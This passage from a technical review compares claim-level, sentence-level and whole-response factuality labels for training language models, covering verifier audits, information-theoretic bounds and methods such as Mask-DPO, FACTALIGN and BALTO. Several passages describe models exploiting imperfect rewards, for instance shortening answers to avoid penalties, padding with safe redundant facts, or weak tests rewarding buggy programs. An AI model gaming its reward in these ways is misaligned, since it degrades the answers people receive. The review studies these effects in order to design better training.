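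Because model labels are cheap, a developer can accept lower quality and buy more. Oh and colleagues trained a small model to find false sentences in summaries, using labels either from people or from a larger model. They estimate that five model labels are worth about one human label. The small model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on false and on correct sentences) of 71.6% with roughly 25,700 summaries labelled by the larger model, against 69.8% with about 5,900 labelled by people. Doubling the model-labelled data lowered balanced accuracy to 69.4%, but using all 102,640 summaries raised it to 73.4%, so the five-to-one estimate is very rough. Even if it took ten model labels to match one human label, model labels would have been cheaper at the prices in *LLMs as Span Annotators*.

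### When the checker rejects a true claim

Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore on 300 claims, half that it had accepted and half that it had rejected. Two of the authors independently read each claim, the text around it and up to ten search results. They decided whether the results supported the claim without seeing VeriScore's verdict or using their own knowledge.

The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled (kappa 0.50). On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same answer 84% of the time (kappa 0.65). Leaving out the disputed claims removed many of the hardest ones, so the higher figure doesn't show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person. VeriScore agreed with one annotator on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%, close to the rate between the two annotators.

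Among claims the annotators agreed on, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Judging from these percentages, about 80 of the rejected claims had an agreed human label, so the 65% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way.

Before any factuality training, the model in this study wrote biographies with an average of 27.6 claims, of which VeriScore accepted 12.0 and rejected 15.6. If the audit's rates held for all of them, the search results would support about 5.5 of the rejected claims and 11.6 of the accepted ones. Almost a third of the supported claims would then carry an error label in training. In answers to more general factual requests, VeriScore rejected fewer claims, and the share would be about one in seven. These are rough estimates because the audit sample was not random.

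A method that penalises individual claims could teach the model to leave out true details that the checker tends to wrongly reject. The audit also undercounts true claims treated as errors, because the annotators judged only the search results they were shown. When Google returned nothing useful for a true claim, the checker's rejection of it counted as correct.

A single score for the whole response is less sensitive to this problem. If VeriScore wrongly rejects about five claims in each of eight biographies of the same person, all eight scores fall by a similar amount, and GRPO removes this shared drop when it subtracts the group's average. A biography with unusually many hard-to-confirm details would still score too low relative to the others. Claim-level penalties apply to each wrongly rejected statement, even when every other response has the same problem.

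Most of the mistakes were among the rejected claims, so a developer could pay for a second check of only those. BAFE already does this by searching the web only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. A developer could also keep "contradicted" and "no evidence found" as separate labels and penalise only the contradicted claims, though some invented details would then go unpenalised.

Neither remedy would help with false claims that a checker accepts, and those may be more common than the audit suggests. The audit's percentages imply that VeriScore accepted about 7% of the claims that both annotators considered unsupported, but Zheng and colleagues found that it accepted 50% of the unsupported claims in their human-labelled benchmark. The two studies used different responses and human labels, and possibly different models inside VeriScore. A developer would need to audit both accepted and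 rejected claims in responses to the actual training prompts to know which mistake is more common.

### Different claims, different evidence

A checker can also label the same response differently from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. VeriScore also extracted some text that was not worth checking. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 sampled claims were not claims, and elsewhere VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and counted nearly identical statements separately.

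Differences between extraction runs affect claim-level feedback more than response-level scores. If one run extracts a claim about Varnholt's death and the next misses it, a response-level score based on thirty claims hardly changes. A method that scores individual claims would penalise "Oslo" after the first run but ignore it after the second.

Scores for whole models vary less, but still enough to hide a small improvement. When Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice with SAFE on 64 prompts, the two averages differed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Results that use VeriScore's labels as the correct answers are uncertain for the same reason. The second benchmark in the EAVer study consists of such labels, yet VeriScore's macro-F1 was only 63 when Zheng and colleagues ran it on that benchmark with GPT-4.1. The model, the search results and the claim lists could all have changed since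 VeriScore produced the original labels.

The choice of evidence makes a larger difference. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims against web search results and against the person's Wikipedia article. For the model without factuality training, average precision was 35% with web results and 14% with Wikipedia, and the two sources led to the same verdict for only 73% of claims. Switching sources also changed which of the trained models looked better than the untrained one.

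Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, and almost no others. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, stopping at a single Wikipedia page saved about 4.6 cents per response, but for biographies like these it would mean labelling more than half of the web-supported claims as errors.

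## Theory: how much each kind of label can teach

A checker that makes mistakes can still be a good buy if its labels carry enough information for their price. Information theory offers a way to compare labels before training anything: it measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about which claims are false. The unit is the bit. The answer to a yes/no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely, and much less if one answer is almost certain. For a "yes" with probability $p$, the information is

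$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

### Bits per label

Suppose a response has 30 claims, and each is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The whole response is free of errors with probability 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%. A correct/incorrect verdict would be "incorrect" 96 times in 100, so it carries only about 0.25 bits. The 30 claim labels carry 30 × h(0.1), or about 14 bits. The ratio depends heavily on the length of the response and the error rate:

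| Claims | Error rate per claim | Error-free responses | Bits in a verdict | Bits in claim labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 73% | 0.84 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10% | 35% | 0.93 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 10% | 4.2% | 0.25 | 14.1 | 56 |
| 30 | 2% | 55% | 0.99 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Claim labels have the largest advantage on long responses from a model that makes many mistakes. As the model improves, the label for a whole response becomes harder to predict, so this advantage shrinks.

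Other whole-response labels carry more information than a verdict. The number of false claims in the 30-claim response carries about 2.7 bits. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits (*LLM-as-a-Coach*, 2026), and reaches that maximum only if all ten scores are equally common. A preference between two responses carries at most one bit. It carries 0.83 bits if the annotator always picks the response with fewer errors and flips a coin for ties, which would occur in about 17% of pairs.

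Mistakes in the labels reduce these figures. If each claim label has a 10% chance of being flipped, the 30 labels carry about 6.3 bits, while a verdict with the same chance of being flipped carries 0.10 bits. A verdict computed from the noisy claim labels carries only about 0.006 bits, because at least one of the 30 labels will wrongly mark an error in almost every perfect response. A developer with noisy claim labels should therefore count the marked errors instead of rejecting every response that has one.

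These calculations assume that errors are independent, that everyone agrees where each claim begins and ends, and that wrong labels occur at random. All three assumptions favour claim labels, and real annotation violates each to some extent.

### Why more bits may not mean a better model

A verifier that is always wrong provides as many bits of information as one that is always right, because anyone who knew it was always wrong could reverse its labels. But a model trained on those labels without reversing them would learn to state falsehoods.

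A training method may also be unable to use all the information in its labels. For example, GRPO with one reward per response reduces 14 bits of claim labels to a single score before they reach the model. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) takes this distinction between available and usable information from earlier theory.

A few bits can make a large difference, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that picking the best of eight finished training runs conveys at most three bits about the correct answers, although the best run may score far above the rest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the same puzzle in reinforcement learning, which works well on language models even though it often gets a single yes/no reward for many thousands of tokens.

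*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows that the amount of information in labels can be only loosely related to how much a model improves. The experiment rewarded a model for passing unit tests and deliberately corrupted the reward. With 5% of passes and 5% of failures mislabelled, the model's average test score peaked at 0.892. With 30% of each mislabelled, it peaked at 0.869, although each label carried only a sixth as much information, assuming half the attempts were correct. Even with 50% of each mislabelled, which makes the labels pure noise, the score peaked at 0.781, so much of the score did not depend on informative labels. Nearly all of these figures come from single runs, and a peak score overstates the performance of a run that fluctuates, but the sixfold loss of information clearly caused much less than a sixfold loss of performance.

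### A break-even rule

Let $u$ be the useful signal per response and $c$ the price of labelling it, with subscripts for fine and whole-response labels. A budget $B$ buys $B/c$ labelled responses and a total signal of $Bu/c$, so finer labels pay when

$$\frac{u_{\text{fine}}}{u_{\text{whole}}} > \frac{c_{\text{fine}}}{c_{\text{whole}}}$$

If all bits were equally useful, claim labels on the 30-claim response would be better value than a verdict even at up to 56 times the cost. If 10% of the claim labels are flipped but the verdict is accurate, that limit falls to 25 times. Compared with an accurate count of the errors, the limit for accurate claim labels is only about 5 times.

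The price ratio depends on how the annotator reaches the verdict. An annotator who stops at the first error checks 9.6 of the 30 claims on average, so claim labels cost about three times as much as a careful verdict and easily pass the test. But the annotator who stops early also knows where the first error is, and recording its position raises the information from 0.25 to 4.5 bits with almost no extra work. That is the same information per check as labelling all 30 claims. The verdict is poor value here mainly because it leaves out most of what the annotator found.

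If one model call can accurately judge a whole response for a thirtieth of the price of 30 claim checks, that quick verdict teaches more per dollar than the noisy claim labels (25 is less than 30) but less than perfect ones.

### What moves the threshold

Errors that occur together lower the threshold. Suppose a model either identifies Ilse Varnholt correctly or confuses her with another botanist, so that all 30 claims are right or all are wrong. The verdict and the 30 labels then carry the same 0.47 bits, and paying more for the labels gains nothing. If the claims instead come in ten groups of three that are right or wrong together, the threshold is 5. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on reasoning chains, estimates that training a verifier on step labels takes fewer examples by a factor of n/ln n, where n is the number of steps. That factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and would be 8.8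 for 30. Similarly, this estimate applies only if the steps are not redundant. If that can't be established, the thesis treats outcome labels as equally efficient.

For random mistakes, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives how much of the training signal survives. With a yes/no reward in GRPO, the average gap in credit between correct and incorrect responses is proportional to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

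where, in the notation of *Checking the Checkers* (2026), $\rho^+$ is the share of incorrect responses that the verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct ones that it rejects. A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1 and a coin flip has 0. Below 0, training makes the model worse. The audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues implies a $J$ of roughly 0.65 for claims in biographies.

An average can hide claims for which $J$ is close to zero or negative, such as true but obscure details that a search engine rarely finds. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that errors were concentrated in a similar way in programming. Weak tests did little harm to overall performance, but close to half of the reward they wrongly gave went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that the researchers could identify in advance. Buying more labels averages out random flips but not systematic mistakes,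 so a developer should discount biased labels however many the budget allows.

Diminishing returns can raise or lower the threshold. The thirtieth label on one biography probably adds less useful signal than the first label on a new one. If useful signal grew only with the square root of the number of labels per response, 30 labels on one response would provide about as much as 5.5 labels on separate responses, and the threshold would drop from 56 to 10.

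Verdicts on whole responses can also be wasted. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that a prompt contributes nothing to a GRPO update when all its sampled responses receive the same reward. If 4.2% of responses are free of errors, all eight responses in a group will be "incorrect" 71% of the time, and the developer will have paid for eight verdicts that contribute nothing to the update. *T1* (2026) reports the same problem with computer tasks and describes solving it by giving partial credit for each requirement met. Basing the reward on the number of errors would solve it here too, without assigning credit to individual claims.

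### Feedback on segments

The calculations so far treat a label as a static message. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, analyse a learner that acts, receives feedback and tries again. Each episode has $H$ steps, and each step earns an unknown reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. The learner gets one piece of feedback for each of the episode's $m$ equal segments. If an episode is a response and each step is a claim, $m = 1$ corresponds to a whole-response label and $m = H$ to claim labels. They measure performance by regret, the total reward the learner misses by not following the best strategy from the start.

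With binary feedback, the learner sees a thumbs up or down for each segment. The probability of a thumbs up is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the sum of the rewards in the segment. Du and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret grows with

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

and that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of almost this size. For 30 steps and an $r_{\max}$ of 0.5, the factor is:

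| Segments | Steps per segment | Exponential factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1,808 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.3 |

Almost all of the reduction comes from the first few cuts, which suggests that labelling sentences or paragraphs could give much of the benefit of labelling claims. The table doesn't show the exact benefit, because the bounds also contain factors that change more slowly with $m$.

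The exponential arises because a yes/no verdict on a long stretch saturates. If each of 30 steps has a reward of 0.5, the rewards sum to 15 and the probability of a thumbs up is above 99.9999%. If one step's reward drops to 0, the sum is 14.5 and the probability is still above 99.9999%, so the learner would need millions of episodes to detect the bad step. In a three-step segment, the same change lowers the probability from 82% to 73%.

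With sum feedback, the learner receives the total reward for each segment, plus some noise from every step. The best achievable regret does not depend on $m$, apart from logarithmic factors. More segments provide more numbers, but each describes a smaller part of the episode. When the learner adds these numbers to estimate the value of the whole episode, their noise adds up too, which cancels the benefit of having more of them.

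Simulations with 100-step episodes matched both results. As the number of segments rose from 1 to 100, regret fell steeply under binary feedback but barely changed under sum feedback.

Du and colleagues' learner estimates a separate reward for every combination of situation and action, which is impossible for text because almost no situation occurs twice. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) extends the theory to learners that describe each situation and action by a list of features and estimate a weight for each feature. Feedback on one claim can then inform the learner about similar claims. Finer segments still reduce regret exponentially under binary feedback and still make little difference under sum feedback.

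They also allowed segments of different lengths, which matters because sentences and claims vary in length. Each segment adds a term that grows exponentially with its length, so one long segment can dominate the total. Dividing the 30 steps into segments of 20, 5 and 5 instead of three segments of 10 would make the main factor in their bound about seven times larger. Equal segments are best under their analysis, though they leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal ones. A developer who can't afford to label every claim might therefore split the longest passages first.

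### When whole-response labels are enough

Much of the interest in fine-grained labels comes from mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that reward models trained on step labels picked correct solutions more often than those trained on outcome labels, at every dataset size tested. But it compared them on equal numbers of solutions, not equal spending. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) argues that outcome labels contain enough information to learn nearly as efficiently, so such gaps probably come from the training algorithms.

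In their proof, Jia and colleagues turn outcome labels into step labels. The learner has a fixed set of episodes, each with only its total reward. It uses half of them to fit a model of the reward for each step, choosing the model whose step rewards sum most closely to the known totals. It then uses this model to fill in step rewards for the other half and trains on those as if someone had labelled them. They show that this needs more data than real step labels only by a factor polynomial in the number of steps, such as its square or cube.

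Varnholt's biography illustrates why this can work. Suppose an annotator counts two errors in a version with "1912" and "Oslo", and one in a version with "1908" and "Oslo". We can infer that "1912" is wrong, although no one marked it. If the annotator had only labelled each version correct or incorrect, both would be incorrect, and we couldn't infer this from the labels.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, give more precise figures for both cases. The data required grows with $H^4$ when the label is a noisy total, compared with $H^3$ for step labels. Using one label per response therefore takes $H$ times as much data in the worst case. For 30 claims, the break-even price ratio would be around 30, ignoring constants. Du and colleagues found no such increase, probably because in their model the noise in a total comes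 only from its steps, whereas Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and $H$ that is right on average.

When the label records only whether every step succeeded, the data required can grow with $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. This kind of label is the closest match to a "no false claims" verdict, and for 30 steps the bound is about 270 million responses. But the bound describes an extreme case in which a perfect episode almost never occurs. A model that gets 90% of its claims right produces an error-free 30-claim response about once in 24 attempts, so each verdict carries little information but is still useful.

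Preferences can also be enough if they reflect a total. Ren and Xie obtain the same dependence on $H$ for preferences as for noisy totals. Jia and colleagues' error bound for preferences has an extra factor of $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. This factor is again due to saturation. If one response is much better, annotators will nearly always choose it, so their choices will not show how much better it is.

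*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reaches similar conclusions for learners that collect their own data, as GRPO does. With outcome labels, these learners usually need about $H$ times as many episodes. But the gap also depends on the structure of the rewards. The paper constructs a two-step problem in which outcome labels require exponentially more episodes than step labels, because a learner can exploit the rewards' structure only by seeing each reward separately.

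### Does factuality training meet these assumptions?

The assumption that labels are totals holds for some factuality feedback. Error counts and counts of supported claims are totals, and the share of supported claims comes close if responses have similar lengths. A correct/incorrect verdict is not a total, and a preference for overall quality mixes factual errors with style and completeness. The case for whole-response labels is therefore strongest for scores based on counts. But when a developer gets the count by checking every claim, keeping the individual labels costs nothing more. The theory therefore supports using whole-response labels to save money only if someone can estimate the count without checking each claim.

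The coverage assumption fits text poorly. Jia and colleagues' result relies on different paths leading to the same situation, so that the learner can compare what happened before and after it. Many sequences of moves in a game can reach the same position, but in text the situation includes every earlier token, so two responses that differ in their first word can never reach the same situation afterwards. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for token-by-token generation, their coverage condition becomes the much more demanding condition they set out to avoid. Sampling many responses to the same prompt helps, because they often repeat the same claims in different combinations, as in the two versions of Varnholt's biography.

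Outcome labels might also teach a model to check individual claims, even though they don't mark which are false. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a model that writes out its reasoning before predicting whether a solution is correct. It proves that the reasoning must contain information about the individual steps if the prediction is accurate, the outcome depends closely on the steps, and there is no easier way to predict the outcome. Factual verdicts meet the second condition because they depend entirely on the claims. But when 96% of responses contain an error, the third condition fails, because always guessing "incorrect" is right 96% of the time. Training then does little to make the model examine the claims.

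The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the learner can represent the true reward. In mathematics, a reward model can in principle work out from the text alone whether a step is valid. But if a response says of a botanist, "She died in Oslo", nothing in the sentence shows whether it is true, and a label marking it false gives almost no information about where another botanist died. A reward model without search can learn that certain kinds of claims, such as exact dates for little-known people, are often wrong, but it can't learn whether each one is true, however many whole-response totals it trains on. For those claims, a verifier has to look up the answer during training.

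## Training experiments: locating the error versus labelling the whole response

When a verifier has checked each sentence or claim separately, researchers can train two versions of a model on the same responses and verdicts, one with the positions of the errors and one without. Including the positions usually helped. But both versions needed the same detailed checks, so these comparisons can't show whether spending the same money on a larger number of cheap whole-response labels would have worked better.

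### Skipping sentences in a preference pair

DPO raises the probability of everything in the preferred response, including its mistakes. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave out the sentences that would teach the wrong lesson. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers each question several times.
2. ANAH-v2, a model trained to find errors, labels every sentence true or false.
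3. The answer with the highest share of true sentences becomes the preferred response, and the answer with the lowest share becomes the rejected one.
4. Training ignores the false sentences in the preferred response and the true sentences in the rejected one.

The loss for each pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta M_w - \beta M_l)$, where

$$M_w = \sum_{\substack{\text{true } s \text{ in} \\ \text{preferred}}} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}, \qquad M_l = \sum_{\substack{\text{false } s \text{ in} \\ \text{rejected}}} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}$$

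Here $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to sentence $s$ after the prompt and all earlier sentences, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)$ is the same probability for the frozen copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. Ordinary DPO uses the same formula but sums over every sentence. If the preferred biography of Ilse Varnholt wrongly says that she died in Oslo, Mask-DPO does not directly train the model to make that sentence more likely. If the rejected biography correctly mentions her work on mosses, Mask-DPO does not penalize that sentence.

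Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 questions about other topics. They used the same questions, verifier and training settings with and without the mask.

| Model | Sentences judged true by ANAH-v2 | Claims judged true by FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% |

Ordinary DPO achieved about two-thirds of the total gain on both measures. ANAH-v2 also supplied the training labels, so its scores may be too favourable to both trained models. The mask's advantage is 9.1 points with ANAH-v2 but only 2.1 with FActScore. Both kinds of training shortened the answers, but across the test set the masked version produced more true sentences than the untrained model (548 against 461), while the ordinary DPO version produced slightly fewer (447).

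The choice of verifier also mattered. FactTune, an earlier method, uses ordinary DPO but selects its pairs with FActScore. It reached 56.8% on the ANAH-v2 measure and 22.7% on FActScore. On the ANAH-v2 measure, changing the verifier made a larger difference than adding the mask, though that measure favours pairs that ANAH-v2 selected.

Gu and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, always with the mask:

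| Topics | Questions per topic | Total questions | Sentences judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 894 | 3 | 2,682 | 65.0% |
| 2,682 | 1 | 2,682 | 69.0% |
| 1,788 | 3 | 5,364 | 71.6% |
| 2,682 | 2 | 5,364 | 73.0% |
| 2,682 | 3 | 8,046 | 77.5% |

With the same number of questions, covering more topics worked better than asking more questions about each topic. A developer who can check only some responses should probably spread those checks across many topics.

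With one question per topic, masked training scored 69.0%, about the same as ordinary DPO on three times as many questions. This comparison, which Gu and colleagues do not make, suggests that sentence labels could cost up to three times as much as whole-response preferences and still be worth buying. But they tested ordinary DPO at only one dataset size. It might have reached 68% with far fewer questions, in which case masking saved less data at that score, or it might have kept improving with more.

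### Labelling sentences as good or bad

DPO needs two responses to compare, and two responses rarely contain matching sentences. KTO, an alternative training method, needs only a good or bad label for a single text. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) therefore applies KTO to individual sentences, treating each one as a short response to the prompt and the sentences before it.

The training objective adds a whole-response loss and a sentence loss, with twice the weight on the sentence loss. In the whole-response loss, a response counts as good if its F1@100 score (F1@K with a target of 100 claims) is above 0.75. In the sentence loss, a sentence counts as good only if the verifier supports every claim in it. Both losses use the same claim checks, which GPT-3.5 makes using passages from Wikipedia.

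The team trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on these labels and on general preference data. The table shows results after one round of training.

| Training data | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 61.7 | 77.4 |
| General preferences | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| General preferences and whole-response factuality labels | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| General preferences, whole-response and sentence factuality labels | 77.1 | 78.4 |

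The precision results are the stronger evidence for sentence labels. Training on general preference data raised F1@100 but lowered precision by 7.5 points, which means the model made more claims and got a larger share of them wrong. Whole-response factuality labels recovered less than half of that loss. Only the model trained with sentence labels was more precise than the starting model.

However, removing the sentence loss also gives the factuality data much less weight in training, so a fairer comparison would have increased the weight of the whole-response labels. The 4-point difference in F1@100 is also about as large as the effect of a tuning choice. Raising the threshold for a good response from 0.75 to 0.85 lowered the score to 73.7, even with the sentence loss. Huang and Chen note that the sentence loss sometimes made training unstable, and others later tried to retrain the method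 and failed.

Labelling new responses helped more than labelling in finer detail. Huang and Chen sampled and checked new responses from the improved model and trained again, for three rounds in total, and F1@100 rose from 77.1 to 86.5. Training longer on the original responses made the results worse. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to save some of it for later rounds.

### Penalising the wrong words without shortening the answer

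*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual tokens. It studies answers based on supplied documents, where errors tend to be small and widespread. In one financial dataset, only 2.8% of the tokens in an average response were wrong, but 95% of groups of eight sampled responses included at least one response with an error. Labelling an average response "incorrect" would penalise about 35 acceptable tokens for every wrong one.

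In BALTO, a verifier extracts the claims, checks them against the document and marks the smallest wrong part of each false claim. If $N^-$ tokens are wrong and $N^+$ tokens belong to supported claims, the credit for token $t$ is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } t \text{ is wrong} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if } t \text{ belongs to a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose "1912" and "Oslo" take up four tokens in Varnholt's biography and the supported claims take up 20. Each wrong token gets −1 and each token in a supported claim gets +0.2, so the total is zero. If a response has no errors, every token gets zero.

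BALTO includes positive credit because penalties alone encourage short answers. If a model loses credit for false claims and gains nothing for true ones, its safest option is to make fewer claims. With a fixed bonus for every true token, the model could gain credit by adding safe, redundant facts. BALTO ties the bonus to the size of the penalty, so adding true claims does not raise the total.

Li and colleagues tested these alternatives on Qwen3-8B. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of responses with no unsupported claims, followed by the percentage with at least as many claims as the untrained model's response. The datasets are RAGTruth, the financial dataset FinLLM-Eval, and ConFiQA, whose documents contain deliberately false information that the model is supposed to follow.

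| Training signal | ConFiQA | RAGTruth | FinLLM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 / – | 40.4 / – | 34.6 / – |
| GRPO, verdict on the response | 92.8 / 93.5 | 89.8 / 55.6 | 90.2 / 39.1 |
| GRPO, share of claims supported | 94.5 / 95.2 | 92.0 / 73.8 | 91.7 / 51.1 |
| Token penalties only | 91.3 / 92.2 | 86.0 / 64.0 | 78.2 / 36.1 |
| Token penalties, bonus fixed at 1 | 76.3 / 90.2 | 72.2 / 89.8 | 49.6 / 77.4 |
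| BALTO | 97.5 / 96.2 | 98.4 / 71.1 | 92.5 / 57.9 |

BALTO produced the most error-free responses on all three datasets. Its advantage over the better whole-response reward was fewer errors on RAGTruth and fuller answers on FinLLM-Eval. That reward still achieved most of the reduction in errors. Token penalties without the bonus did worse than that reward on every measure, so training on error locations can be less effective than training on whole-response labels if the method uses the locations badly.

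The marks also have to be accurate. When Li and colleagues penalised entire false claims instead of only the wrong words, the FinLLM-Eval result fell from 92.5 / 57.9 to 82.4 / 46.8, below that of the whole-response reward, which uses no locations. Leaving 20% of the wrong tokens unmarked did less damage (87.5 / 55.7) than marking 20% of the true factual tokens as wrong (76.5 / 43.4). The two tests add different amounts of noise, because wrong tokens are so rare that mislabelling a fifth of the true ones could easily produce more false marks than real ones. Even so, a verifier that often rejects true claims, as VeriScore did in the audit by Amatya and colleagues, looks risky for this kind of training.

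Locating the errors adds very little training time. BALTO and the share-of-claims reward use the same verifier call, and asking the verifier to also return the wrong words increased checking time by 3%, or about 1% of total training time. Li and colleagues measured this on only 15 samples, but such a small increase makes sense because the verifier already has to identify what is wrong with a claim to reject it.

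The verifier used in training also judged the final responses, but a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, preferred BALTO's answers to those of the whole-response version, which was trained on the share of claims, in about 63% of comparisons on RAGTruth and FinLLM-Eval. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, it preferred the whole-response version on FinLLM-Eval 58% of the time. The Qwen3-4B model trained with BALTO matched the untrained model's number of claims in only 42% of its answers, so the balanced credit did not fully prevent shorter answers.

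### Rewards restricted to claims

Some methods apply rewards only to the tokens that state claims, which is different from locating errors. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to list its claims and give a confidence score for each. In the last stage of training, a true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and a false one subtracts 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being true. GRPO then applies the combined result to all the claim tokens in the response. If a response scores higher than the others in its group, its false claims get positive credit too.

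The mask excludes the tokens that express confidence from this reward, so the model doesn't learn to sound certain about everything. This final stage raised the share of true claims on FactBench, a set of user questions, from 82.5% to 84.4%. That gain combines the effects of the reward and the mask.

The stage before it raised the share by more, from 78.1% to 82.5%, and from 49.2% to 64.7% on biographies. It used DPO pairs in which both versions made the same claims but one had corrected confidence scores. The verifier's verdicts on individual claims determined which scores to correct. Locating the errors allowed Liu and Wang to build pairs that differed only where the model needed to change.

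### Corrections written by people

Human corrections produce the same kind of pair. For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct a model's image descriptions and its answers to questions about images. The corrections covered 1,400 prompts, with an average of 2.65 corrected segments in 64 words. Each original response and its correction formed a preference pair. A modified version of DPO then gave the corrected segments five times the weight of the unchanged text.

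Human evaluators found errors in 55.5% of the trained model's 146 test responses, compared with 74.7% for the original model and 72.6% for LLaVA-RLHF, a model trained with about 10,000 ordinary preference pairs. The claim that 1,400 corrections outperform 10,000 preferences comes from this comparison, but the two projects used different starting models and training methods. Yu and colleagues had also tuned their model on a standard set of questions about images, which by itself lowered the error rate to 65.1%, so about half of the improvement did not depend on the corrections.

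Their data-scaling experiment is more informative because it kept the starting model the same. They replaced the corrections with 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's preference pairs about factual errors. Training on about 200 corrected responses matched the error rate from all 2,200 pairs. The error rate fell faster as they added corrections than as they added preference pairs, and it was still falling at 1,400 corrections.

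That is a ratio of eleven to one, but much of it probably has little to do with marking the errors. Most importantly, the annotators supplied the right text. If a model misreads a clock, it can learn the actual time from a correction, but from an error span it can learn only that its answer was wrong. The corrected response also keeps the original's style and most of its wording, so the model can't wrongly learn that people preferred it for its length or tone.

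The preference pairs also came from another project, while the corrections were to the model's own responses. This difference can matter a great deal. When Gu and colleagues built their pairs from another model's answers, the share of true sentences fell from 77.5% to 59.4%.

To test the effect of the extra weight on corrected segments, Yu and colleagues also trained with ordinary DPO on the same corrected pairs. The error rate was 57.5%, compared with 55.5% with the extra weight, a difference of three responses out of 146. The corrected text was clearly useful, but there is little evidence that giving the training method the location of the corrections helped much more.

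Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, found a similar pattern for general quality. They had Claude 2 make small improvements to the less preferred responses in an existing dataset, and trained a reward model on the original and edited versions. The model scores each token, and a response's score is the average of its token scores. Since most of the text is the same in both versions, training mainly raises the scores of words Claude added and lowers the scores of words it replaced, without anyone having to label individual tokens.

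They then trained LLaMA-7B with PPO and compared its answers with those of a fixed reference model. The win rate was 46.5% with ordinary preference pairs, 51.2% with edited pairs and one reward per response, and 51.6% with edited pairs and token rewards. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points, so token rewards made no clear difference to quality, but they halved the time PPO took. Claude both made the edits and judged the answers, which may have favoured the models trained on edited pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues' edited pairs also led to better models than their A/B choices did, so three studies suggest that pairs with small, deliberate differences are good training data.

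Better text does not always help. Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. After training, only 39.4% of the model's sentences were true, a lower share than before training. They suspect that the difference in prompts caused the drop. Making a small edit to the model's own answer avoids this problem.

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) build closely matched preference pairs without human annotators or rewritten responses. Their model describes an image sentence by sentence, producing several candidates for each sentence, and two object detectors check whether the objects mentioned are in the image. Each pair contains a sentence that passes and one that fails, both following the same error-free text, so DPO applies only to the sentence where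 the error first appears. They focus on first errors because removing an invented object from one sentence made further inventions less likely in later ones. They report about 92% fewer invented objects on one benchmark. Object detectors are a cheap way to check image descriptions, but they can't check biographical facts such as when someone moved to a city.

### When finer feedback did worse

The main contrary evidence comes from image generation. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on overall ratings with reward models trained on more detailed scores. It used about 5,000 generated images, each rated by nine people for how satisfying it was. AI models provided the detailed scores, which covered up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt. The detailed reward model first predicted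 these attributes and then combined them into an overall score.

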